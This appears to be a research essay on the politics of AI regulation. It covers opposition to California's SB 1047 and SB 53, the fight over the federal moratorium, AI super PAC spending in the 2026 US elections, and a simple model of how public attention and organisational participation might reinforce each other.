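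The committee lists are no longer useful once the bill reaches Governor Newsom, because nobody has to record conversations with him in the bill file. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes lobbying against it by the investor Ron Conway, a major Newsom donor. The account is partisan and doesn't establish that Conway changed the outcome. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, though its letter was largely about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs.

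Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's author thinks nobody sincerely held this view, because most opponents had feared the bill would cover too many models, not too few.

### Why SB 53 had fewer opponents

Wiener's next AI safety bill became law a year later. The Senate's final analysis listed 48 registered supporters and eight opponents. All eight opponents were business or trade associations, and all were among the 21 organisations that had opposed SB 1047 or wanted it amended in June 2024.

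The supporters had changed more. About three-quarters of them had been on neither of the two 2024 lists. The newcomers included the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Safety research groups still supported the bill, but its backers were no longer mostly AI specialists and small startups.

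Narrower duties probably explain most of the drop in opposition:

| | SB 1047, as amended in June 2024 | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess models and prevent severe harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
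| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |

SB 53 also has a lower maximum penalty, at $1 million per violation. Under the April 2024 version of SB 1047, the developer of a $100 million model could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation. Large developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so SB 53 mainly required them to continue practices they said they already followed.

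SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, which mattered to people outside the large companies too. Li had warned that developers would avoid building on a model that someone else might have to switch off. Startups and academics, who depend on other people's models, had little reason to make the same complaint about SB 53.

The second explanation is the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. SB 53's sponsors based their case on it, matching the bill's provisions to four of its recommendations. Li, one of the report's three leaders, had written the article that gave opponents of SB 1047 their best-known academic argument. The report did not endorse any bill, but an opponent calling SB 53 unscientific would have had to dispute a document that she had helped to write.

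Changes in company positions are harder to establish. Anthropic went from asking for changes to supporting the bill outright. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fought SB 1047 but did not oppose SB 53 in their own names, though TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association did oppose it. The largest AI companies may have accepted the bill, or they may have gone back to letting their associations object for them.

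Timing may also have helped SB 53. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the duty to publish safety frameworks. That left opponents a summer to campaign against the duty, while opponents of SB 1047 had half a year to campaign against rules that were in the bill from the start.

These explanations overlap, because the veto led to the report and the report recommended the milder duties in SB 53. A bill with both strict duties and a supportive expert report would help to separate them.

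### A threat unites groups with different aims

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The moratorium covered far more than frontier safety, so organisations with no interest in frontier models also stood to lose from it.

Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 40 states and territories wrote to Congress to object on 16 May, less than a week after the committee published the text. More than 100 organisations, including civil rights groups and a union of Google workers, signed another letter on 19 May. The House still passed the budget bill by one vote on 22 May. In June, 260 state legislators and then 17 Republican governors also objected.

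The moratorium threatened powers and laws that several groups already had or hoped to win soon. State officials wanted to protect their own powers, whatever they thought about AI. Child-safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots and social media. Artists wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Safety groups feared that Congress would block state bills on frontier models without replacing them with a federal law.

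Those differences gave the moratorium's supporters a chance to divide the coalition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had objected on behalf of children and musicians, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some of these laws. Critics said the exemptions were too weak to protect those laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

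Many of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium would have opposed AI safety legislation like SB 1047, and several had supported the moratorium until it was clear that it would fail. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws proposed leaving child safety to the states, which could give child-safety groups less reason to join such a coalition again.

### New York and Illinois

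Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes took New York's RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Encode supported the bill, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, the trade group Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM.

The fight continued for six months after the legislature passed the bill, because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes before she would sign. In December more than 150 parents, organised by two campaign groups, asked her to sign it unchanged. She secured amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support. Their reaction fits the explanation that companies support bills with narrower duties, though by then they also had SB 53 to comply with.

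Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, brought back one of the duties that California had dropped. It requires independent audits from 2028, the same year that SB 1047 would have. The list of its opponents would help test whether SB 53's milder duties kept opposition to that bill small. A raw count would mislead, though, because anyone can register a position online in Illinois through a "witness slip", and a campaign can collect thousands of slips from individuals.

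### Press coverage, progress or each other?

Press coverage is the weakest explanation for how opposition to SB 1047 grew. Fortune (2024) reported in late August that the bill had captured national attention because of vocal pushback from Silicon Valley. Pluribus News also attributed the coverage to the controversy. On this account, organisations were already fighting over the bill before the press took notice, although the coverage may then have drawn in some later participants, such as actors and members of Congress.

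The timing of the opposition fits the bill's progress through the legislature better than it fits the stakes on paper. The trade associations, which employ permanent lobbyists in Sacramento, had joined by April. Developers and investors became conspicuous after the Senate had passed the bill almost unanimously, when it had a real chance of becoming law. The number of opponents doubled between April and June even though a new minimum training cost of $100 million made the bill narrower, so higher stakes cannot explain the increase.

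If a bill would cost a company $10 million and has a 5% chance of passing, the expected cost is $500,000, and the company may leave the matter to its trade association. If amendments cut the cost to $6 million but the chance of passing rises to 50%, the expected cost is $3 million, so the company has six times as much reason to fight the milder bill.

AB 2013, a less publicised Californian bill from the same year, followed a similar course. It required developers to describe the data they used to train AI, so it was more about privacy, copyright and consumer protection than safety. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the committee analyses to trace the bill's passage. Some groups opposed it early, and the Assembly replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". More opponents appeared when the bill reached the Senate's Judiciary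 Committee, and senators then limited it to generative AI.

Shen and colleagues give no counts, so nobody can compare the growth in opposition to AB 2013 with the growth in opposition to SB 1047. The two bills went through the same legislature in the same year, probably with many of the same lobbyists. Still, AB 2013 caused nothing like the national argument over SB 1047, which suggests that a bill's progress can attract opponents even without much publicity. The California Labor Federation also joined in support of AB 2013 at the Senate stage because it was worried about employers using AI to judge workers.

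Organisations also followed each other. The Chamber of Commerce gathered signatures for its coalition, and Y Combinator gathered them from founders. Pelosi's statement and the letter from members of Congress both cited Li's article, according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten. On the supporters' side, Encode Justice recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union, according to Dean Ball, a writer who opposed the bill.

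Groups mostly joined because allies recruited them, not through an attention cascade of the kind Granovetter modelled, in which each joins once enough others have. A barrier suppliers' association that signs the Chamber's letter may not know how many others are involved. It agreed because an ally asked, perhaps expecting the ally to return the favour on a bill about road contracts.

The supporters' numbers are another reason to doubt that general attention drove the process. Anyone who read about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 could have joined either side, yet the number of opponents rose from 9 in April to more than 150 by the end of August, while the number of supporters started at 41 and reached roughly 50 at most. The lists miss a few late supporters who wrote to the governor instead. A serious chance that the bill would become law, combined with organisers who could call on large networks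 of companies, would produce such a lopsided increase, but news coverage alone probably would not.

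## What happened when AI groups spent money on the 2026 US elections?

In the 2026 elections for Congress, groups often got involved because their opponents already had, whereas the campaign against SB 1047 grew mainly because organisers recruited their allies. The first large AI super PAC launched in August 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 its rivals had outspent it.

### One super PAC leads to another

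Leading the Future, the industry-backed group that wants light federal rules to override state laws, started with more than $100 million in pledges. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, spending it against candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and supporting potential allies in both parties. The threat of such spending can be enough to influence candidates, because one who has watched a colleague lose may decide to say nothing about AI.

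Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, complaining that "vast resources" had gone to the other side, as Pigman reported. Guardrails Alliance also formed to oppose Leading the Future, according to Reuters. Some individual donors reacted the same way. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in an interview for *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising because he feared politicians would stop speaking freely about AI.

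All these people said they joined because of their opponents' money, which is better evidence that they were reacting to it than the order of dates alone. However, saying so also helps them raise funds, because donors respond to a rich opponent. Leading the Future likewise calls itself the counterforce to a wealthy safety movement. It launched within two months of the Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, so it may itself have been a reaction to that defeat.

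Meta concentrated on state elections. It set up two committees, Forge the Future for races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for races in Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. Two other Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant. By 22 June, Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in total.

In mid-October, Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. That total covered the whole election cycle, and most of the safety groups' spending had gone to primaries months earlier. The new activity that month came from smaller groups. Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election advertisements, worth $1.2 million, against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

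### Money raised and money spent

The best measure of campaign activity is independent expenditure, the money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. It can be far lower than the sums groups announce.

In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By 14 October its main committee had reported receiving $76.0 million and paying out $52.2 million, but $47 million of those payments went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Most of that went to the group's own Democratic and Republican arms, Think Big and American Mission, which then bought advertisements, so adding the transfers to the advertising spending would count the same money twice. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts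 the whole network's independent expenditure at $37.3 million by late November, just over a quarter of the announced total.

Some of the $140 million never arrived, including the Brockmans' second $25 million. Some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Even the money that appears in filings can be hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

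Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action doesn't count as election spending. The nonprofit had passed only about $24 million to its three super PACs, according to filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

The table compares several organisations' counts of what the groups spent. The April figures come from Transformer's tracker, the July figures from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the 20 October figures from a CNBC count reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Gage took the November figures from Transformer's tracker. The last row, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, gives broader totals, including Public First's own.

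| Spending up to | Count | Industry side | Safety and populist side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | Transformer | $8.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Early July | Citation Needed | $24.7 million | $20.8 million (Public First only) |
| 20 October | CNBC | about $34 million | about $39 million |
| 6 November | Transformer, in Gage | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Late November | Citation Needed | $37.3 million | – |
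| After the election, broader totals | NDTV Profit | at least $54 million | over $63 million (Public First only) |

The count for 6 November adds up to $72.3 million, but its industry figure of $27.9 million is probably too low. More than two weeks earlier, CNBC had already found about $34 million in industry spending, and a running total can't fall, so the tracker must have left something out. Citation Needed's industry figure of $37.3 million would bring the total to about $82 million and cut the safety and populist groups' lead from $16.5 million to about $7 million.

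The broader totals in the last row probably include state races, issue advertising and running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count of congressional spending would exclude.

All these counts predate the post-election reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December. The advertising totals shouldn't change much, because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two. The new reports should give more detail on late donors and leftover cash. The AI groups were small compared with President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., whose post-election report showed $471 million in spending in 2026, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*.

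### The fight over Alex Bores

By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and $21.3 million of that (42%) went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the state legislator who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the primary would probably decide who went to Congress.

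Think Big spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores. One of its early advertisements criticised his policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Later ones attacked his character by pointing out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, had spent $100,000 to support him in 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of these included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

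Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, spent at least $13.2 million supporting Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. CNBC put the figure at about $15 million. The group's ads presented Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of unregulated AI and written a law to hold large technology companies to account. Dream NYC, a super PAC whose main donors included an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, added more than $1.7 million.

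Both sides therefore told voters that AI safety mattered. The group behind the later attacks questioned whether Bores was the right person to work on the issue but did not dispute the goal, even though it opposed much of the regulation he wanted.

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. The result doesn't show whether the $8.2 million spent against him caused his defeat. Without outside money he might have lost by more, because his supporters outspent his opponents by a wide margin.

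According to NEPM's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), published the day before the vote, the advertisements, letters and text messages had mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Bores went further, telling the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He saw the race first-hand, but he also has an obvious reason to look for a benefit in the spending, because he lost.

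The $21 million spent on messages in one district very probably made Bores better known. Making voters care more about AI is harder, and neither account included a measurement of whether that happened. Even without AI money, the race would have attracted reporters, because the other candidates included a member of the Kennedy family and George Conway, a former Republican known for criticising Trump.

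Outside New York, the spending probably had at most a modest effect on AI's public salience. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the pollster David Shor found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to figures Zvi quotes. That year included the Bores race and almost all the AI groups' spending on primaries.

There is better evidence that the race affected donors. On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the previous ten days, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios. OpenAI employees objected strongly after Bores lost, and Greg Brockman later withdrew his planned second donation. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group and said he would not give again.

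### Advertisements that never mention AI

In most other races, voters had little chance to learn what the groups wanted. Koltai studied more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported candidates with pro-Trump or anti-Trump messages, depending on the audience. The Los Angeles Times quoted an advertisement for an Oregon Democrat that was about drug companies and local jobs.

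Advertisements that don't mention AI give voters no reason to think more about it, so most of this spending can't have raised attention to AI directly. The groups apparently wanted to elect friendly candidates more than to persuade the public about policy. The industry had good reason to avoid AI in its advertisements because the subject was unpopular. The safety groups had public opinion on their side but still often chose other subjects, perhaps because they doubted that AI would decide many votes.

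Opponents could still use the money to draw attention to AI. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received about $5 million in support from Leading the Future's network. A group supporting Democrats ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign", according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In this race, industry spending helped its opponents raise concerns about data centres, but not about severe risks from advanced systems.

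Leading the Future, the largest industry network, saved much of its money for the autumn but then spent little of it. It still had $31.5 million in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might be still to come. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

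A researcher at Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the prospect of losing jobs to AI. Leading the Future may also have preferred primaries from the start. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the group thought primaries were a better place to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. That would explain the early spending, but not why more than $20 million was left at the end. The group says it is preparing for 2028.

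### Data centres on the ballot

Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states on 3 November, by Gage's count. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Unlike a vote for Congress, each measure covered a single subject, so an AI issue clearly decided the results.

The measures are a poor guide to the whole country, though. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Cato opposes a national ban on data centres, but its point about the wording is fair. Places where people are already angry are also more likely to hold such a vote.

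In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That seems to be a much wider effect, but the poll doesn't measure how many votes the issue changed. Voters can have several major factors at once, so a loyal Democrat who dislikes AI could truthfully call it a major factor and still have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned it. The question also combined the two subjects, so the answers don't separate concern about AI systems from anger about data centres.

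Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim favours regulation, so he had reason to claim a larger victory. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, Republican technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues that the Iran war and its effects at home were among voters' main concerns, and that the Republican Party's ties to large technology companies made things worse.

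These accounts can fit with the exit poll. AI could have mattered to most voters but changed the outcome in only a few places, because it reinforced choices that many had already made for other reasons.

### Why win rates don't show what the money achieved

After the election, each side could cite results that looked like success. Leading the Future and Public First pointed to the candidates they had supported, while Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a group led by a former official from Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, pointed to the defeats of candidates they had opposed.

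| Group | Result | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races then uncalled | Many ran in safe seats |
| Public First | 10 of 17 candidates won | Its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | All 11 targets lost | Nearly all were Republicans |

A group that gives money to 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning, and to eight who each have a 30% chance, should expect about 41 winners even if the money has no effect (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.2). Leading the Future could have achieved its record by choosing likely winners. In the general election, it lost three competitive races it had entered: Graham's and two for the House.

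A poor record can hide a real effect in the same way. If spending raised ten outsiders' chances from 10% to 30%, they would probably still lose about seven of the ten races, but win about two more than they would have without the spending.

The Democratic landslide distorts the records further. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, which made groups look effective if they opposed Republicans and weak if they supported them. This probably explains why the Democrats Public First supported did well while its Republicans mostly lost. The two groups that targeted candidates had a perfect record, but nine of their ten separate targets were Republicans. That record also counts one of those Republicans, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, twice, because both groups opposed him.

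The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, after Guardrails Alliance spent money against him. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain this result, because both candidates were Democrats. The spending may have helped Gonzales-Torres, but so may anything voters disliked about the incumbent.

Whether AI groups' spending in Florida's 25th district counts as successful depends on whether it is judged by the primaries or the general election. Think Big, part of the industry's network, spent $310,000 to help Jared Moskowitz in the Democratic primary. Public First's Republican arm spent about $1.6 million helping Scott Singer win the Republican primary. Moskowitz then beat Singer in November, giving the industry's network a win in a contested seat and Public First a loss, although both sides had done most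 of their spending before the two men faced each other.

To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to compare candidates who started with similar chances, some with outside support and some without. Primaries would be the best place to look, because primary voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party. Even there, a big difference in money would not always show whether it affected the result. One losing candidate in a Montana Republican primary told the Los Angeles Times that $877,000 in advertising for his opponent had "crushed" him, but he lost by 30 points and might well have lost without it.

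Election results also don't measure influence over the winners, which may be what a group wants most. The industry's record on this is mixed too. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds in his successful campaign for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the anti-MAGA advertisement, called for federal guardrails. But blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one, and NDTV Profit notes that access to lawmakers can be enough to win concessions.

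Politicians may also act on what they believe the money did. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi before the vote that one test would be whether people clearly understood industry money as a central reason for candidates' defeats. If members of Congress now think that taking such money loses elections, it will buy less influence, even if Graham and the others actually lost because of the Iran war.

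## Do attention and participation reinforce each other in AI policy?

During the 2026 elections, money from each side prompted the other to contribute more, so participation led to more participation. This does not establish whether participation and public attention reinforce each other. Researchers have studied parts of such a loop for AI, but no published study appears to have measured the effects in both directions together. A simple model shows how strong the two effects would have to be to form a loop, and why they would be hard to detect.

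### The loop as two equations

Let P stand for participation in AI safety policy in a given month and A for attention to it, both measured as the amount above their usual level. Then

P(this month) = b × P(last month) + c × A(last month) + outside events

A(this month) = f × A(last month) + g × P(last month) + outside events

The number b is the share of last month's participation that carries over, and f is the corresponding share for attention. Each unit of last month's attention adds c units of participation, and each unit of last month's participation adds g units of attention. The two reinforce each other only if c and g are both above zero. If only c is above zero, organisations are following the news. If only g is, organisations can make news, but the coverage doesn't bring in more participants.

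Suppose, using invented numbers, that b = 0.8, f = 0.5, c = 0.1 and g = 0.3, and that a series of AI incidents adds 1 unit of attention every month. If participation had no effect on attention, attention would level off at 2 units, because half of it would fade each month and the incidents would replace it. Those 2 units would sustain 1 unit of participation.

With g at 0.3, that unit of participation eventually sustains another 0.6 units of attention, which sustain another 0.3 units of participation, and so on. Each round is 30% as large as the one before, so the additions shrink towards zero. Attention settles at 2.86 instead of 2, and participation at 1.43 instead of 1, so the loop makes the effect of the incidents 43% larger.

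| Time since the incidents began | Attention without the loop | Attention with it | Participation without the loop | Participation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 2.55 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 1.43 |

After six months, participation would be 0.60 if attention and participation reinforced each other and 0.57 if they did not. Real lobbying records are too imprecise to show that difference, so a test would need years of data.

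Runaway growth, in which each round is bigger than the last, requires

c × g > (1 − b) × (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the share of participation lost each month multiplied by the share of attention lost. In the illustration it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, while c × g is only 0.03. Whether organisations stay matters as much as whether they join, because if they stayed longer, so that b was 0.95, the right-hand side would fall to 0.025 and the same weak links would produce runaway growth.

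Participation can be very persistent, as it was in Baumgartner and colleagues' data on American lobbying. Part of that persistence reflects big policy areas staying big, so it probably overstates how long a surge of new lobbying would last. Growth in participation and attention would also have to stop at some point, because the number of organisations and the space in the news are limited.

Economists call a pair of equations like this a vector autoregression, and they have a standard test for links such as c and g. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve a forecast that already uses the other series' own past (*grangersearch*, 2026, a paper on software for such tests). The name is misleading because one series can improve forecasts of another without causing it, as a falling barometer does with storms.

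### Does the public lead Congress?

The closest published test for AI is *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024). It measures attention among the public, members of Congress and the New York Times, using 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 newspaper articles, all from 2017 to 2019. It uses keywords to identify three framings of AI: innovation, which is about economic growth; ethics, which includes bias, inequality and safety; and competition, mainly with China.

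He then compared weekly counts. The table shows how much Congress's messages rose, relative to their weekly average, when one of the other series rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing. The p-value in brackets is the probability that a link at least that strong would appear by chance if no real link existed.

| Framing | Rise in public messages | Rise in newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
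| All messages about AI | 22.4% (0.003) | 13.1% (0.024) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (0.015) | 18.0% (0.012) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (0.149) | 13.6% (0.079) |
| Competition | 3.7% (0.733) | 3.7% (0.736) |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's messages was associated with only 2.4% more messages from the public. Schiff takes this contrast as a sign that the public leads, but the figures compare messages from the same week, so they can't show which side moved first. The statistical link was about equally strong both ways, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.002. The percentages probably differ mainly because Congress sent only a handful of messages a week, so its total varied far more in percentage terms than the public's 31,000.

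Even the 22.4% may be too high. It is based on Congress averaging 6.66 messages a week, but 1,477 messages over three years is more than nine a week. At that rate, the increase would be about 16%.

Schiff's second analysis, a vector autoregression with all three series, is better evidence of whose attention moved first. It allowed each week's attention to depend on the previous two weeks. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no such effect on the public. The method still requires an assumption about which series moves first within a week, but the result suggests that the public led Congress modestly. Barberá and colleagues, whose 2019 study Schiff cites, found no such lead for the general public across 100 policy topics, so AI may be unusual.

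Schiff's conclusion that the public didn't lead Congress on AI ethics is uncertain. The estimate for ethics was 13.1%, which is not negligible, but it was too imprecise either to rule out zero or to establish that ethics had less influence than innovation.

Something else probably also influenced Congress. Between 2017 and 2019, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Campaign groups, universities and companies are obvious candidates, but Schiff's data don't include them as separate participants, so the study measures neither c nor g. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, and people who post about #AI are probably keener on technology than the average voter.

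In Germany, researchers coded 1,035 statements about AI from two newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019. Technology, business and education were prominent in all three, but the favoured solutions differed. For example, parliament talked most about investment and education, while the newspapers gave more weight to regulation and to action outside government.

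The newspapers and parliament became more alike in the second year, when regulation grew more important in both. Politicians may have followed the press, the press may have followed politicians, or both may have reacted to the national AI strategy Germany adopted in between. Comparing only two years can't show which explanation is right. The consultation took place only once, so the researchers couldn't track changes in what interest groups wanted.

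### Can organisations put AI in the news, and does it matter to readers?

Participation can raise public attention through the press only if organisations get into the news and the news affects readers. Companies have long managed the first part. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of pre-ChatGPT reporting by six British outlets and found that most articles on AI centred on industry concerns, and that industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. However, launching a product is not taking part in policymaking, so this is only indirect evidence about whether participation raises attention.

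Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) come closer to policy by studying the industry's influence. The most common narratives they found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that AI serves the national interest. These findings describe the industry's arguments but do not show whether they increased coverage of AI.

How much coverage interest groups get also seems to depend on the country. *Media Systems and the Representation of Interest Groups in AI Policy Debates* (García-García) analysed 31,277 news items published between 2018 and 2024 in eight newspapers from Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. British and American papers represented a wider and more balanced range of groups, while Italian and Spanish papers more often amplified groups close to the dominant ideologies. The same press release might therefore get different amounts of attention in London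 and Madrid. The study did not examine whether coverage brought new groups into the debate or whether lobbying came before the coverage.

The effect on readers may be limited. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, surveyed the same Dutch adults several times after ChatGPT launched and analysed 2,056 news articles about it from January to October 2023. They estimated each person's exposure from how often the person used each news outlet and how many articles about ChatGPT the outlet had published in the previous four weeks.

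People with more exposure were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with fairly high exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to change society, or on whether they expected the change to be good or bad.

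If AI safety works the same way, groups that win coverage could make more people aware of the subject without making them more worried. The comparison is fairly uncertain, since articles about a chatbot can cover anything from homework to share prices. Dubèl and colleagues didn't ask how AI ranked against other issues, so their results don't directly measure public salience.

Two more recent studies examine how AI policy is discussed, but neither tests whether attention changes how many organisations take part. *The AI Regulation Agenda in Traditional Mass Media*, by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues, analyses 8,608 articles published in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States between January 2020 and July 2025. Articles about innovation tended to favour self-regulation, while those about risks and ethics favoured stricter rules. *Who sets the AI Agenda* (2026), a conference paper,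 is about how the president and Congress discuss AI governance.

### How to build the missing dataset

To estimate c and g, a researcher would need to track several AI issues each month, such as frontier safety, children's use of chatbots, jobs, copyright and data centres. If the researcher tracked only safety, a rise in general interest in AI would look like a rise in interest in safety. Tracking all five would let the researcher check whether participation in the safety debate grew more than participation in the others during months when safety received unusually heavy coverage. Five issues tracked from January 2020 to December 2026 would give 420 monthly observations.

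The best existing count of participation has only 24 observations. Tanglis and O'Grady count American AI lobbyists in each quarter from 2020 to 2025. A model with four quarterly lags each of participation, media attention and government attention would have to estimate 13 numbers per equation from 20 usable quarters, so it could produce almost any result. Their count also covers all AI lobbying, not just lobbying on safety.

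Other records have more exact dates:

| What to measure | Record | How exact the timing is |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Comments to agencies, new lobbying registrations | Day |
| Participation | Positions on Californian bills | Date of each committee hearing |
| Participation | Large election advertisements | Within a day or two |
| Participation | Regular lobbying reports | Quarter |
| Media attention | News stories on each issue | Day |
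| Public interest | Internet searches | Week or month |
| Public salience | Polls that rank issues | Irregular |
| Government attention | Hearings and bills | Day |

A better measure of participation than the sum of all records is the number of organisations that take any recorded action on an issue each month, with a separate count of those acting for the first time. A sum would treat one election advertisement and one template letter as equal amounts of participation, and mass comments from individuals would outnumber all other records. The separate count is needed because the first equation is about new entrants, while the total number of organisations includes those that joined years ago.

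The two sides also need separate counts. Campaigners for strict rules usually want attention, but a trade association that is getting its way in private may want none. If one side's activity raised attention and the other's lowered it, a combined count could put g near zero even though both effects were strong.

The researcher would then have to decide which records concern AI safety. A workable rule would include any act that addresses severe harm from advanced systems, put vague headings such as "AI oversight" in a separate category, and count preemption under every issue it affects. The researcher could run the analysis with and without the vague category, and a result that depended on that category would be weak. Two people should code the same sample independently, so that readers can see how often the coders disagree.

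The right lag may depend on the type of participation, since a campaign group can send a comment within days but a company may take months to open an office in Washington. Researchers should choose the lags before seeing the results, because trying many and reporting the best one would make chance patterns look like effects. Leech and colleagues have published the data and commands from their study of American lobbying and government activity, which could serve as a template.

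### One event can move everything

The release of a powerful new model such as ChatGPT can increase news coverage, government activity and lobbying at once. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate about AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in all four legislatures studied: the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Lobbying works very differently in these places, so a shared cause is more plausible than four local lobbying campaigns that happened to succeed at the same time.

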